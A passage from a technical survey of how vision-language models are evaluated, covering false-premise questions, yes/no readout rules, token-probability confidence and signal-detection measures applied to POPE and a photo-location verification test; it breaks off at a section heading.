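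Some replies reject the premise and then answer anyway, as in "I don't see a magazine, but it would be in the lower half." Suresh and colleagues flag such mixed replies separately. In PVFH-Bench, they affected the ranking. The original judge, Qwen3.5-Flash, marked 68.6% of Seed-2.0-Lite's replies to the hardest questions correct, which put that model second. A stricter judge, GPT-5.4-mini, marked 54.3% of the same replies correct, and Seed-2.0-Lite fell to fourth. Wang and colleagues found that this model often corrected the question and then gave the position of a similar object, or of the absent object as if it were there.

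A person also graded 200 replies without seeing the verdicts of the judge, Qwen3.5-Flash. The two agreed on 96% to 98% of replies to the three easier types of question but on only 92% of replies to the hardest type, where mixed replies matter most. For MMOOC, people agreed with the judge models on 96.8% of decisions about whether a model had refused correctly, but on only 89.3% of ratings of the explanations. Judges are therefore accurate enough to establish a 30-point gap between two kinds of question, but less reliable for ranking models a few points apart.

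Questions are hardest to score when the false detail is irrelevant to the answer. In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested models on 500 film clips. One clip shows a man in a maroon polo shirt and a woman in a red dress. The question calls the shirt blue and asks for the color of the dress. "Red" is true, but the test counts it as wrong because the expected answer is "The visual detail in the question is incorrect."

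MMOOC treats similar questions the opposite way. In its separate "misleading premises" category, a question might describe an ordinary photograph as a 1920 painting by Picasso and ask what object is in the center. The model is supposed to name the object, so the two benchmarks could give opposite marks to the same behavior. It is safer to record separately whether a reply corrects the false detail and whether it answers the rest of the question correctly. "The shirt is maroon, and the dress is red" would pass on both counts. The conflict does not arise when a question asks where a missing magazine is, because there is no position to report.

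### Why the test needs true premises

Both kinds of spatial question in PVFH-Bench always have a false premise. A model that replied "That object is not in the image" to every spatial question would score 100% on them, but it would fail anyone asking where a newspaper is when the image does contain one. The plain yes-or-no question about the newspaper would not reveal this failure, because the model could still answer yes.

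A tester can fix this by matching each false-premise question with one whose premise is true. For the same photograph, the tester would also ask whether the newspaper is in the upper or the lower half. As with matched yes/no questions, a model that rejects every premise or accepts every premise then has a paired accuracy of zero.

The film-clip test has such controls. Each false-premise question copies a true-premise question and changes one detail, and both come with the same options, including one for reporting a visual error. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 94.0% of the false visual premises but answered only 50.2% of the matching true-premise questions correctly. OmniVinci, an open model, rejected only 6.6% of the false premises but answered 75.4% of the true-premise questions correctly. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that Gemini chooses the rejection options too often, a problem that testing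 false premises alone would miss. Gemini scored only 10% to 20% in MMOOC. The tests differ in many ways, but the explicit option to report an error probably helped Gemini in the film-clip test.

Testers can also ask the same question about an altered picture. Guo, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *From Routing Signals to Selective Review*, used 120 pairs of images, one with the object and one with it digitally removed, and checked the answers by hand. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B answered 96.3% of questions correctly when the object was present and 37.2% when it was absent. Adding an instruction to check that the object was there raised accuracy to 83.2% when it was absent but lowered accuracy to 89.3% when it was present. A test using only the edited pictures would have shown the 46-point gain but not the 7-point loss.

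Such losses are not inevitable. On MMOOC's open-ended questions, Qwen3.5-27B refused 84% of the visual false premises and answered 92% of the misleading-premise questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.6's rates were 34% and 22%. The questions in the two sets are not matched, and the misleading-premise questions also contain false details, so comparing the two sets is a rougher check than using true-premise pairs.

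### Training a model to judge the premise first

Li, Fang and colleagues also used their pipeline to produce training data for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They first fine-tuned the model on worked examples of examining a question's premise before answering. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to each question and learns to favor those that score above the group's average. A response earns points for following the required format, for a correct answer and for sound reasoning, which another language model grades. They score the reasoning separately because a model can reach the right verdict through reasoning that contradicts it.

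Overall accuracy at judging premises rose from 75.9% to 79.5%. It improved for all three types, most for cognitive premises (from 71.2% to 75.5%) and least for reasoning premises (from 84.3% to 86.8%). By the same calculation as before, the model caught about 70% of false premises, up from about 64%, and accepted about 89% of true premises, up from about 88%, though rounding could explain the latter change. The gain therefore did not come from rejecting more questions indiscriminately.

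The test scored only whether the model judged the premise correctly, so it is unknown whether its answers to true-premise questions got worse. A model could correctly accept that a picture shows two dogs and then misreport what they are doing. The training and test questions also came from the same pipeline, so part of the gain may come from the model learning how that pipeline generates false premises. Testing on questions that people wrote about other images would show how much of the gain carries over.

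## Reading the answer and the confidence out of the model

For yes/no questions, a program can record each output as yes or no without a judge to interpret a long reply. The rule it follows is called the readout. The program can search the reply for the answer, compare the scores the model gave to "yes" and "no", or allow the model to write only those two words. With any of these methods, the recorded answer may differ from the one the model gave.

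### Searching the reply for the answer

Models often reply in sentences, which a program has to reduce to "yes" or "no". For example, Stanford AIMS Lab's *MARINE*, a collection of recorded answers, includes a reply from LLaVA-1.5-7B that begins "Yes, there is a handbag in the image" when the model was asked about a handbag in a POPE photograph that has none.

*eval pope*, a copy of LLaVA's scoring script for POPE, keeps the text before a reply's first full stop, removes the commas and looks for the words "No", "no" and "not". It records a no if it finds any of them and a yes otherwise. The invented replies below show where this rule fails.

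| Reply to "Is there a handbag in the image?" | Recorded answer |
|---|---|
| No, there is no handbag. | no |
| There isn't a handbag. | yes |
| NO | yes |
| I can't tell. | yes |
| (empty reply) | yes |
| Yes, beside a man who is not looking at it. | no |

Most of these mistakes add yes answers, so a fault in the script can look like a yes-bias in the model. The reply in capitals could realistically occur, because EvalScope's *POPE*, a version of the test for an evaluation toolkit, prompts the model for "YES or NO without an explanation". With that prompt, this script would record every "NO" as a yes.

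A safer script counts replies it cannot parse separately from yes and no. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) scored such replies as wrong in a multiple-choice test, on the grounds that they had not answered the question. That is fair when measuring accuracy, but on a yes/no test, a "wrong" reply to a negative question counts as a false acceptance, even if the model never said yes.

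### Comparing the scores of "yes" and "no"

A tester with access to the logits can ignore the text and check whether "yes" or "no" had the higher score as the first token. But each word can appear as several different tokens. LLaVA-1.5's vocabulary has four for "yes" ("yes" and "Yes", each with and without a leading space) and another four for "no".

In their October 2026 audit, Jayakumar and Thilak examined a rule they had found in evaluation code that compares token 3582 ("yes") with token 1217 ("no"), both in lower case and without a leading space. LLaVA-1.5-7B never produced either as its first token in 9,000 questions. It produced "Yes" with a leading space 3,893 times and "No" with a leading space 5,107 times. The space comes from how LLaVA's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, treats words in the middle of a text. The answer is such a word because it follows the label that opens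 the model's turn at the end of the prompt.

The rule therefore compares two tokens that both scored lower than a third. On POPE's adversarial version, the model answered no to 1,644 questions, and the rule recorded 924 of these answers as yes. It never recorded a yes as a no. Jayakumar and Thilak's own rule compares the highest score among the four forms of "yes" with the highest among the four forms of "no", which recovers the answer the model would write. The table shows how the two rules record the same outputs.

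| POPE adversarial, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Eight-token rule | Two-token rule |
|---|---|---|
| Positive questions recorded as yes | 1,174 | 1,438 |
| Positive questions recorded as no | 326 | 62 |
| Negative questions recorded as yes | 182 | 842 |
| Negative questions recorded as no | 1,318 | 658 |
| Yes-rate | 45.2% | 76.0% |
| Hit rate | 78.3% | 95.9% |
| False-acceptance rate | 12.1% | 56.1% |
| F1 | 82.2% | 76.1% |

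F1 is twice the number of correct yeses, divided by the sum of that doubled number and all the errors. For the eight-token rule, this is 2,348 / (2,348 + 182 + 326), or 82.2%. The two-token rule more than quadruples the false-acceptance rate but lowers F1 by only 6.1 points, because 264 of the 924 misread answers were wrong noes that the rule turned into correct yeses. The other 660 became false acceptances.

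The two-token rule gives a false-acceptance rate of 33% on the random version, 45% on the popular one and 56% on the adversarial one, while the real rates are 3%, 7% and 12%. The inflated rates don't look suspicious, since they rise in the same order as the real ones and the model seems to accept absent objects more often when they are more plausible. The two unused scores seem to reflect some of the model's evidence. The rule misread 81% of the "no" answers to positive questions in all three versions, but only 31% to 50% of those to negative questions. Jayakumar and Thilak can't say how strongly the scores are linked to the evidence, because they saved only which score was higher.

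It is unclear how common the mistake is. Jayakumar and Thilak examined six papers that report LLaVA-1.5-7B's results on the adversarial questions before and after a correction. The F1 scores before correction range from 73.5% to 82.1%, and none of the papers states its readout. In five of the six, the reported improvement is smaller than the 6.1 points that the readout alone can produce. This is a reason to ask for the readout, but it does not show that any of the six used the two-token rule, and results parsed from the model's text would be unaffected. The audit also ran the model with its weights compressed to 4 bits each, so the 6.1-point shift might be larger or smaller at full precision.

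### The same rules on other models

Token numbers are specific to a vocabulary, so the number for "Yes" in LLaVA-1.5 stands for unrelated text in Qwen2-VL. Jayakumar and Thilak compared three methods on four other models: copying LLaVA's numbers, looking up the right numbers in each model's own tokenizer, and parsing the reply. The table gives F1 on the adversarial questions.

| Model | LLaVA's two tokens | LLaVA's eight tokens | Model's own tokens | Parsed reply |
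|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 66.7% | 0% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.7% | 0% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 77.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.7% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 66.7% |

On any balanced test, always answering yes gives an F1 score of 66.7%, and never answering yes gives 0%. In a closer look at 500 questions, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral had a yes-rate of 100% under the two-token rule and 0% under the eight-token rule, while its real yes-rate was 54.6%.

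InstructBLIP shares LLaVA's token numbers, so the eight-token rule works for it, but parsing failed because the text that the program extracted did not begin with the answer. The program picked up a "yes" from elsewhere every time. In a later rerun of mPLUG-Owl2, a storage error also produced only yeses. A tester who sees a yes-rate of exactly 0% or 100% should therefore check the raw outputs first, even though some early models really did answer yes to everything.

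### Allowing only yes or no

The third method restricts what the model can write. The simplest way is to add an instruction such as "Answer only yes or no", which the model may not follow. A stricter way is to block every token except chosen forms of "yes" and "no", so that every reply can be read as one or the other.

Blocking tokens does not avoid the spelling problem. If a tester allowed LLaVA-1.5 to write only token 3582 or 1217, it would write whichever had the higher score, and the results would match those of the two-token rule, including the 924 errors. The errors would be harder to find because the saved replies would actually contain "yes".

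Forcing a yes-or-no answer also hides cases in which the model would have said something else. Suppose the most likely first token is "I", with 70%, as the start of "I can't see that part of the picture", while "Yes" has 4% and "No" has 2%. A model restricted to "Yes" and "No" answers yes. It also can't reject a false premise. Logit comparison has the same weakness unless the tester checks that the highest-scoring token was a form of "yes" or "no".

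### Three yes-rates for one model

Even with a sound readout, published yes-rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial questions fall on both sides of 50%. Chan and colleagues report 57.9%, the audit reports 45.2%, and *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) reports 43.0% for the model before any fine-tuning.

| Study | Questions | Yes-rate | Hit rate | False-acceptance rate | Accuracy |
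|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayakumar and Thilak | 3,000 | 45.2% | 78.3% | 12.1% | 83.1% |
| Chan and colleagues | 3,000 | 57.9% | 90.1% | 25.7% | 82.2% |
| Chodavarapu | 444 | 43.0% | 74.8% | 11.3% | 81.8% |

Chan and colleagues do not report the hit rate or the false-acceptance rate, but both can be calculated from their other figures. When half the questions are positive, the two rates add up to twice the yes-rate (115.8%), and the difference between them is twice the accuracy minus one (64.5%). The three studies found very similar accuracy but differ on whether the model's errors are mostly wrong yeses or wrong noes.

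With 444 questions, a yes-rate is uncertain by about 4 points in either direction, so chance could explain the gap between 43.0% and 45.2%, but could not plausibly explain the gap between either figure and 57.9%.

Chan and colleagues added "Answer only 'yes' or 'no'" to each question and placed a system message, a general instruction, before the image, while the template in the audit has neither. Such details can matter a lot. When Jayakumar and Thilak switched LLaVA-1.6-Mistral from LLaVA-1.5's template to its own, its yes-rate on the same 500 questions fell from 54.6% to 41.4%, while F1 fell by only one point. The drop in yes-rate is about as large as the disagreement over LLaVA-1.5 and, like that disagreement, crosses 50%. In a separate multiple-choice test, Chodavarapu found that new wording alone raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 38.3% to 48.5%. Prompt wording is the most promising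 explanation for the disagreement, but nobody has run LLaVA-1.5-7B on these questions with both prompts and everything else unchanged.

Numerical precision may contribute. In the audit, the "yes" and "no" scores differed on average by only 0.7 for wrong "yes" answers and about 1 for wrong "no" answers, so the small score shifts caused by compressing the model could flip some answers. But Chodavarapu fine-tuned the model with 16-bit arithmetic. If the POPE runs also used 16-bit arithmetic, the lowest of the three yes-rates came from an uncompressed model, and compression would not explain why the audit's figure is below 50%.

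The decoding method is another possible explanation. Jayakumar and Thilak always took the highest-scoring token, but Chan and colleagues do not say how they chose tokens. Sampling answers according to their probabilities would change the yes-rate, but probably not enough. Based on the average score gaps in the audit, the yes-rate would be roughly 50%, still well short of 57.9%.

The yes-rates of 45% and 58% each describe LLaVA-1.5-7B with one prompt and one configuration. Until someone changes these settings one at a time, neither figure can be treated as the model's general yes-rate.

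### Turning token scores into a confidence

The most direct measure of confidence uses the probabilities of the first token. Add up the probabilities of all forms of "yes", do the same for "no", and divide:

P(yes) = p(yes forms) / (p(yes forms) + p(no forms)).

The model's confidence is P(yes) if the recorded answer is yes and 1 − P(yes) if it is no. With a single token for each word, the formula for P(yes) gives the same result as the one based on the logit gap. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach for multiple-choice questions about images, dividing the probability of each option's label by the total for all the labels.

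The sum and the highest score can point to different answers. Suppose "Yes" has 30%, "yes" 15%, "No" 35% and "no" 2%. The model writes "No", the most likely token. But the forms of "yes" add up to 45% and those of "no" to 37%, so P(yes) is 45/82, or 55%, and the model's confidence in its own answer is only 45%. Jayakumar and Thilak recommend the highest score for recording the answer, since it matches what the model writes. The sum is better for confidence because it counts every spelling of an answer. A tester can use both if the report says so.

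The total in the denominator is also worth saving. In the earlier example, where "Yes" had 4% and "No" had 2%, P(yes) is 67%, which looks like moderate confidence even though the model was 94% likely to begin with something else.

For longer replies, the tester has to find the answer first. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* searched each reply for the first option letter and took the probability at that position. That probability is hard to interpret if the model reasoned in writing before answering. Once the model has written "There is no refrigerator, so the answer is", the next token is almost certain to be "no", however doubtful the reasoning was.

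*Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (2024) points out that turning logits into probabilities does not make those probabilities match how often the answers are correct.

### Repeated answers and stated confidence

Another way to estimate confidence is to ask the same question many times with random sampling turned on and count the answers. If eight out of ten replies are yes, the confidence in yes is 80%. For a model that answers in one word, this gives only a rough estimate of the probability that the logits give directly. For example, a model with a 75% probability of yes will answer yes ten times out of ten about 6% of the time. If the software always picks the highest-scoring token, the replies will be nearly identical and the apparent confidence will be close to 100%, even when yes and no have similar probabilities.

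Repetition is more useful for models that reason first, because each reply can follow a different line of reasoning. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) extends this in text-only models by taking one complete reply, replacing single tokens with other likely ones, letting the model continue many times from each replacement, and recording the final answers. This shows where in the reply the answer could still change, but it requires a very large number of runs. Testers can also vary the wording of the question between repetitions. Agreement then depends partly on how sensitive the model is to wording, unlike agreement on one fixed prompt.

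The easiest method is to ask the model to state its confidence. The request has to be precise, because a reply of "No, 10%" may mean a 10% chance that the object is there or a 10% chance that the answer is right. Dang and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking for a separate probability for each option. They did not require the numbers to add up to 100, so a model could give every option a low probability when it was uncertain.

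When a reply contained no number, Dang and colleagues recorded its confidence as 50 out of 100, which can distort a study of overconfidence. If 80 replies state 95% and 20 state nothing, the average becomes 86%, lower than any confidence the model stated. Counting missing values separately is better. Dang and colleagues also found that stated confidence often differs from token probability for the same answer, so neither can replace the other.

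### When the provider hides token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model can use all three methods. With a commercial model, the available methods depend on what the provider's API returns. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* reports that OpenAI and Together AI returned token probabilities in December 2024. Dang and colleagues used these probabilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. What the API returns can differ between models from the same provider and can change over time, so the tester has to check it for the exact model.

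An interface may return only the few most likely tokens, but these are often enough to estimate P(yes). If "Yes" has a probability of 97% and the least likely token on the list has 0.1%, then any form of "no" missing from the list has at most 0.1%. Four missing forms would total at most 0.4%, so P(yes) would still be at least 99.6%.

If the interface returns only text, an evaluator can still estimate confidence by sampling repeated answers or by asking the model to state its confidence. Repeated sampling requires the provider to allow random sampling, and each extra reply adds to the cost. Stated confidence works with any model that follows the instruction to give it.

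### What to log and report

Before a full run, Jayakumar and Thilak recommend putting about 100 questions to the model with the exact prompt and checking which first tokens it produces. Any form of "yes" or "no" missing from the readout can then be added. For the full run, a tester should keep and publish:

- the exact model version and the complete prompt, including any system message and the labels that open each turn
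- the numerical precision, the software version and how the model chose its tokens
- for every question, the raw reply, the number and text of the first token, and the scores of all forms of "yes" and "no"
- the readout rule and the number of replies it could not read
- the counts of yes and no answers to positive and to negative questions, from which others can recompute every rate
- the method used to obtain confidence, its exact wording or number of repetitions, and how many values were missing

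## Separating a preference for yes from an inability to tell

A model that answers yes to half of all negative questions may lean strongly towards yes, or it may barely be able to tell negative questions from positive ones. Requiring more evidence before each yes is a good remedy only for the first problem. To find out which problem a model has, a tester needs its answers to both kinds of question.

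### Six measures from four counts

Every answer to a yes/no question falls into one of four groups. Jayakumar and Thilak obtained the counts here for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's adversarial questions.

| | Model answers yes | Model answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Positive question | hit (1,174) | miss (326) |
| Negative question | false acceptance (182) | correct rejection (1,318) |

All the usual measures come from these four numbers, and each leaves something out.

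| Measure | Calculation | Result | What can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (hits + correct rejections) / all questions | 83.1% | whether the errors are wrong yeses or wrong noes |
| Hit rate | hits / positive questions | 78.3% | every wrong yes; always answering yes gives 100% |
| False-acceptance rate | false acceptances / negative questions | 12.1% | every wrong no; always answering no gives 0% |
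| True negative rate | correct rejections / negative questions | 87.9% | the same, since it is one minus the rate above |
| Yes-rate minus base rate | (false acceptances − misses) / all questions | −4.8 points | errors in opposite directions, which cancel out |
| False-positive share of errors | false acceptances / (false acceptances + misses) | 35.8% | how many errors there are |

Guan and colleagues used the last two in HallusionBench to detect a preference for yes or no, calling them "Pct. Diff" and "FP Ratio". They always point in the same direction, because

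yes-rate minus base rate = error rate × (2 × false-positive share − 1).

A model can look neutral in both its yes-rate and its share of errors that are wrong yeses, yet still be very inaccurate. Gemini Pro Vision (2023) had a yes-rate 2 points below the base rate, and 48% of its errors were wrong yeses. But its accuracy was 36.9%, compared with 46.0% for random guessing. Random guessing has no preference for yes, but it looked slightly biased, with a yes-rate 8 points above the base rate, because yes was the correct answer to only about 42% of the questions. On an unbalanced test, testers should therefore compare both measures with the values random guessing would give.

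The names are also confusing. Chodavarapu uses "yes-bias" for the plain yes-rate on a balanced test, so a "yes-bias" of 0.43 means the model leans towards no.

### Evidence and a threshold

Signal detection theory separates the two problems. It comes from research on how people make perceptual decisions under uncertainty (Cacioli, 2026, *LLMs as Signal Detectors*). The theory assumes that each question produces some evidence for yes. In LLaVA-1.5, the yes logit minus the no logit can serve as this evidence. Questions whose correct answer is yes usually produce more evidence than questions whose correct answer is no, but the amount varies within each group, so a graph of the evidence shows two overlapping bell curves. The model answers yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

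Lowering the threshold produces more hits and more false acceptances, and raising it reduces both. The model can get more hits without more false acceptances only if the curves overlap less, which means it has to get better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

Both quantities can be calculated from the hit rate H and the false-acceptance rate F. The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If the negative curve is centered on 0, the positive curve on d', and both have a standard deviation of 1, then a threshold at t gives z(F) = −t and z(H) = d' − t. Subtracting one from the other gives the sensitivity, which is the distance between the curves:

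d' = z(H) − z(F).

The criterion is the distance from the midpoint between the curves to the threshold, t − d'/2, which works out as

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2.

A negative c means the model is biased toward answering yes, and a positive c means it is biased toward answering no. With the threshold at the midpoint (c = 0), accuracy on a balanced test is 50% for a d' of 0, 69% for 1, 84% for 2 and 93% for 3.

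These formulas clarify why three studies disagreed over LLaVA-1.5-7B's yes-rate on the adversarial questions.

| Study | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayakumar and Thilak | 78.3% | 12.1% | 1.95 | +0.19 |
| Chan and colleagues | 90.1% | 25.7% | 1.94 | −0.32 |
| Chodavarapu | 74.8% | 11.3% | 1.88 | +0.27 |

The studies agree on how well the model tells present objects from absent ones. Their results differ almost entirely in how readily it says yes, as one would expect if the prompt were the cause. *Represented but misread* (2026) provides evidence that prompts can have this effect in text-only models. The researchers asked models whether texts were AI-generated and changed the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%. In 14 comparisons, the models gave a usable mix of answers under every condition. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14, while sensitivity shifted reliably in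 only three, and by 0.10 on average. A measured criterion (c) therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

The faulty two-token readout made the model look both much more inclined to say yes and less able to tell questions whose answer is yes from those whose answer is no. Its hit rate of 95.9% and false-alarm rate of 56.1% give a d' of 1.58 and a c of −0.94.

Sensitivity can also reveal differences that the simpler bias measures miss. *EmotionHallucer* (2025) pairs true and false statements about emotions, many of them about people in images and videos. GPT-4o's yes-rate was only 1 point below the base rate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 7 points above it. But d', calculated from the published accuracies, is 0.95 for GPT-4o and 1.33 for Gemini, which means Gemini was better at distinguishing true statements from false ones despite its stronger preference for yes.

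### Rates of 0% and 100%

The formulas don't give finite values if a model answers every positive or every negative question the same way, because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of yes answers and 1 to the number of questions before calculating each rate. If a model answers yes to all 1,500 positive and all 1,500 negative questions, both rates become 1,500.5/1,501. Then d' is 0, as it should be, and c is −3.4. With 50 questions of each kind, the same behavior gives a c of −2.3, so extreme values of c partly reflect the size of the test.

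In a small test, a single answer can also change d' substantially. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) examined a system built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B that judges from photographs whether earthquake-damaged buildings are unsafe. The system flagged 10 of 37 unsafe buildings and none of the 28 others. With the correction, d' is 1.52 and c is +1.35. If the system had wrongly flagged one of the 28, no correction would have been necessary, and d' would have been 1.19. The strong bias against flagging would have remained, with a c of +1.21.

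Some researchers, including Zhou, correct only rates of 0% or 100%, and others correct every rate. Either is defensible, but a comparison has to use the same rule throughout.

### When one curve is wider than the other

The formula for d' assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. If they are not, d' can change when only the threshold moves. Suppose the evidence has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for negative questions, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.67 for positive questions. A threshold of 1.5 gives a hit rate of 62% and a false-acceptance rate of 7%, so d' is 1.8. Lowering the threshold to 0 raises the hit rate to 88% and the false-acceptance rate to 50%, and d' falls to 1.2. The model would seem to have become worse at the task, although the evidence is the same.

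Cacioli tested three text-only models on factual questions and found that the distributions of evidence for correct and incorrect answers had unequal widths in all 42 conditions. These figures do not apply to yes/no questions about images, but they are a good reason to check the assumption of equal widths.

Anyone with access to the logits can separate a preference for yes from an inability to tell by drawing a full ROC curve, which plots the hit rate H against the false-alarm rate F at every threshold on the logit gap. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen positive question has a larger gap than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 50% for a model that can't tell them apart and 100% for one that always can, and it doesn't require the gaps to follow a distribution of any particular shape.

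Plotting z(H) against z(F) instead should give a straight line if both curves are bell-shaped. Its slope s is the width of the negative curve divided by the width of the positive one. If s differs clearly from 1, a better measure of sensitivity is the one that *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) gives, which can be written as

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(F)).

When s is 1, d_a equals d'. Cacioli's version multiplies z(H) by s instead, which is correct only if s is defined as the reciprocal of the s used here. Without logits, a tester can build a rougher curve from stated confidence by treating answers such as "yes, 90%", "yes, 60%" and "no, 60%" as steps on a single scale. Neither the area nor d_a shows where the model's threshold lies, so the tester still needs H and F.

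### Checking where a photo was taken

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *GeoContext*, applied signal detection theory to checking where a photo was taken. A delivery company, for example, may use a model to check that a driver's photo of a drop-off point matches the address. In the paper's test, GeoVerify, the model receives a street-level photo and the name of a place, with no city, coordinates or description, and must judge whether the photo was taken within 150 meters of that place. It must answer yes or no and state a confidence between 0 and 1.

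The correct answer comes from the distance between the recorded coordinates of the photo and the place, so no human or model has to judge it. For questions whose correct answer is no, Zhang and Wang chose decoys in five distance bands, from just over 150 meters to 6 kilometers. Where possible, they chose decoys that people would use to describe their location about as often as the true place. Otherwise a model might reject a famous museum just because the photo shows an ordinary street. The test used 100 photos from 90 sites in 30 cities.

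Two controls tested whether the models were using the photo. Replacing it with a photo from another continent lowered the false-acceptance rate across the five models from 37.7% to 5.0%. Replacing it with a plain gray image lowered the rate to 0% for every model. The swapped photo is the more informative control, since a model can reject a gray image because it is blank. Claude Haiku 4.5 still accepted 18.1% of the claims about swapped photos, close to the 20% threshold at which Zhang and Wang had committed in advance to calling the task invalid.

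The next table shows the overall rates, and the criterion for the nearest and farthest decoys.

| Model | H | F | F with swapped photo | c, nearest | c, farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.5% | 35.1% | 3.5% | −1.14 | −0.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 13.1% | 0.0% | +0.23 | +1.04 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.4% | 43.8% | 0.0% | −0.41 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.4% | 18.8% | 0.0% | +0.39 | +0.70 |
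| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 61.1% | 18.1% | −0.68 | −0.37 |

Sensitivity rose with distance for every model:

| d' by decoy distance | 150–300 m | 300–700 m | 0.7–1.5 km | 1.5–3 km | 3–6 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.68 | 1.61 | 2.16 | 2.34 | 2.36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 1.24 | 1.44 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.07 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 1.13 |
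| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| All five pooled | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 1.03 | 1.20 |

No model reached a d' of 1 on the nearest decoys, which matter most to a company whose driver may have stopped one street away. Gemini accepted about 79% of these decoys and Opus about 35%, as calculated from d' and c.

Zhang and Wang had also decided in advance to call the pooled result informative if d' was below 0.5 for the nearest decoys and above 1.5 for the farthest. They would have taken a d' above 2 for the nearest decoys to mean that models had already solved the task. The pooled values were 0.33 and 1.20, so they reported the result as inconclusive by their own rule. The pooled values are a poor guide to any single model because the five models differed so much. Only Opus met both conditions. Gemini's d' was too high for the nearest decoys, and the other three models'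 d' values were too low for the farthest.

Each model's c rises with distance because distant decoys produce less evidence for yes, which moves the midpoint between the two curves away from the threshold. The threshold itself does not change, since the prompt does not identify a decoy's band and the positive questions are the same for every band. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* that a criterion calculated from yes/no labels depends on a test's mix of examples, so it cannot be compared across tests. This applies to POPE's versions too. In Jayakumar and Thilak's audit, LLaVA-1.5-7B's c was about +0.55 on the random version and +0.19 on the adversarial one, although the positive questions and the model's answers to them were identical.

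### How accuracy can rank the weaker model first

The overall rates for Gemini and Opus show why accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between models with different thresholds. For Gemini,

d' = z(93.5%) − z(35.1%) = 1.51 + 0.38 = 1.90 (after rounding)

c = −(1.51 − 0.38) / 2 = −0.57.

For Opus,

d' = z(47.2%) − z(13.1%) = −0.07 + 1.12 = 1.05

c = −(−0.07 − 1.12) / 2 = +0.60.

Gemini is much better than Opus at telling true claims from false ones, but it answers yes readily, while Opus answers yes only when the evidence is strong. If p is the share of claims that are true, H is the rate of yes answers on true claims, and F is the rate of yes answers on false claims, then accuracy is p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F). This gives 64.9% + 28.6% × p for Gemini and 86.9% − 39.7% × p for Opus. The two models are equally accurate when p is 32.2%, and Gemini is more accurate when p is higher.

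| Base rate | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 5 | Always answering no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79.2% | 67.1% | 50% |
| 32% | 74.1% | 74.2% | 68% |
| 10% | 67.8% | 82.9% | 90% |

Opus has the higher accuracy when fewer than about 32% of the questions are positive. About 10% of GeoVerify's questions seem to be positive, since the published percentages for most models fit about 108 positive and 940 negative questions. At that proportion, a program that rejected every claim would be more accurate than both models.

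Opus answered only about a third as many questions because it cost more to run, so its hit rate is probably based on 36 positive questions and uncertain by about 16 points either way. Even at the top of that range, its d' would be about 1.5, below Gemini's 1.9. Unequal curve widths would not reverse the order either, unless the negative curve was more than twice as wide as the positive one, and Cacioli's models showed the opposite pattern.

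A company that mainly wants to avoid accepting false claims might still prefer Opus if neither model is adjusted. But if Gemini's threshold could be raised until it accepted only 13.1% of decoys, as Opus does, the equal-width model predicts that Gemini would still accept 78% of true claims, compared with 47% for Opus. Raising the threshold requires a graded score that separates Gemini's strong yeses from its weak ones.

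### Wrong yeses with high confidence

Stated confidence does not provide that score for most of these models. Across all five, the median confidence was 0.85 for false acceptances and 0.95 for correct ones, and 83.8% of false acceptances had a confidence of 0.8 or more. The table shows this share for each model. Multiplying it by the model's false-acceptance rate gives the last column, the share of all decoys that the model accepted with a confidence of 0.8 or more.

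| Model | False acceptances with confidence of at least 0.8 | Decoys accepted with confidence of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.8% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97.6% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 99.5% | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 19% |

The two columns rank the models differently. All 177 of Qwen3-VL-8B's false acceptances were confident, but it accepted relatively few decoys. Haiku was less confident in its errors but made so many that it confidently accepted twice as large a share of decoys as Qwen3-VL-8B did. A company that sent every yes with confidence below 0.8 to a human reviewer would catch about 90% of Opus's false acceptances and none of Qwen3-VL-8B's. The figure for Opus is based on only about 41 false acceptances, four of them confident.

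These results cover only wrong "yes" answers at one confidence level. They do not measure calibration, such as whether answers given with 0.95 confidence are correct 95% of the time.

### When sensitivity is negative

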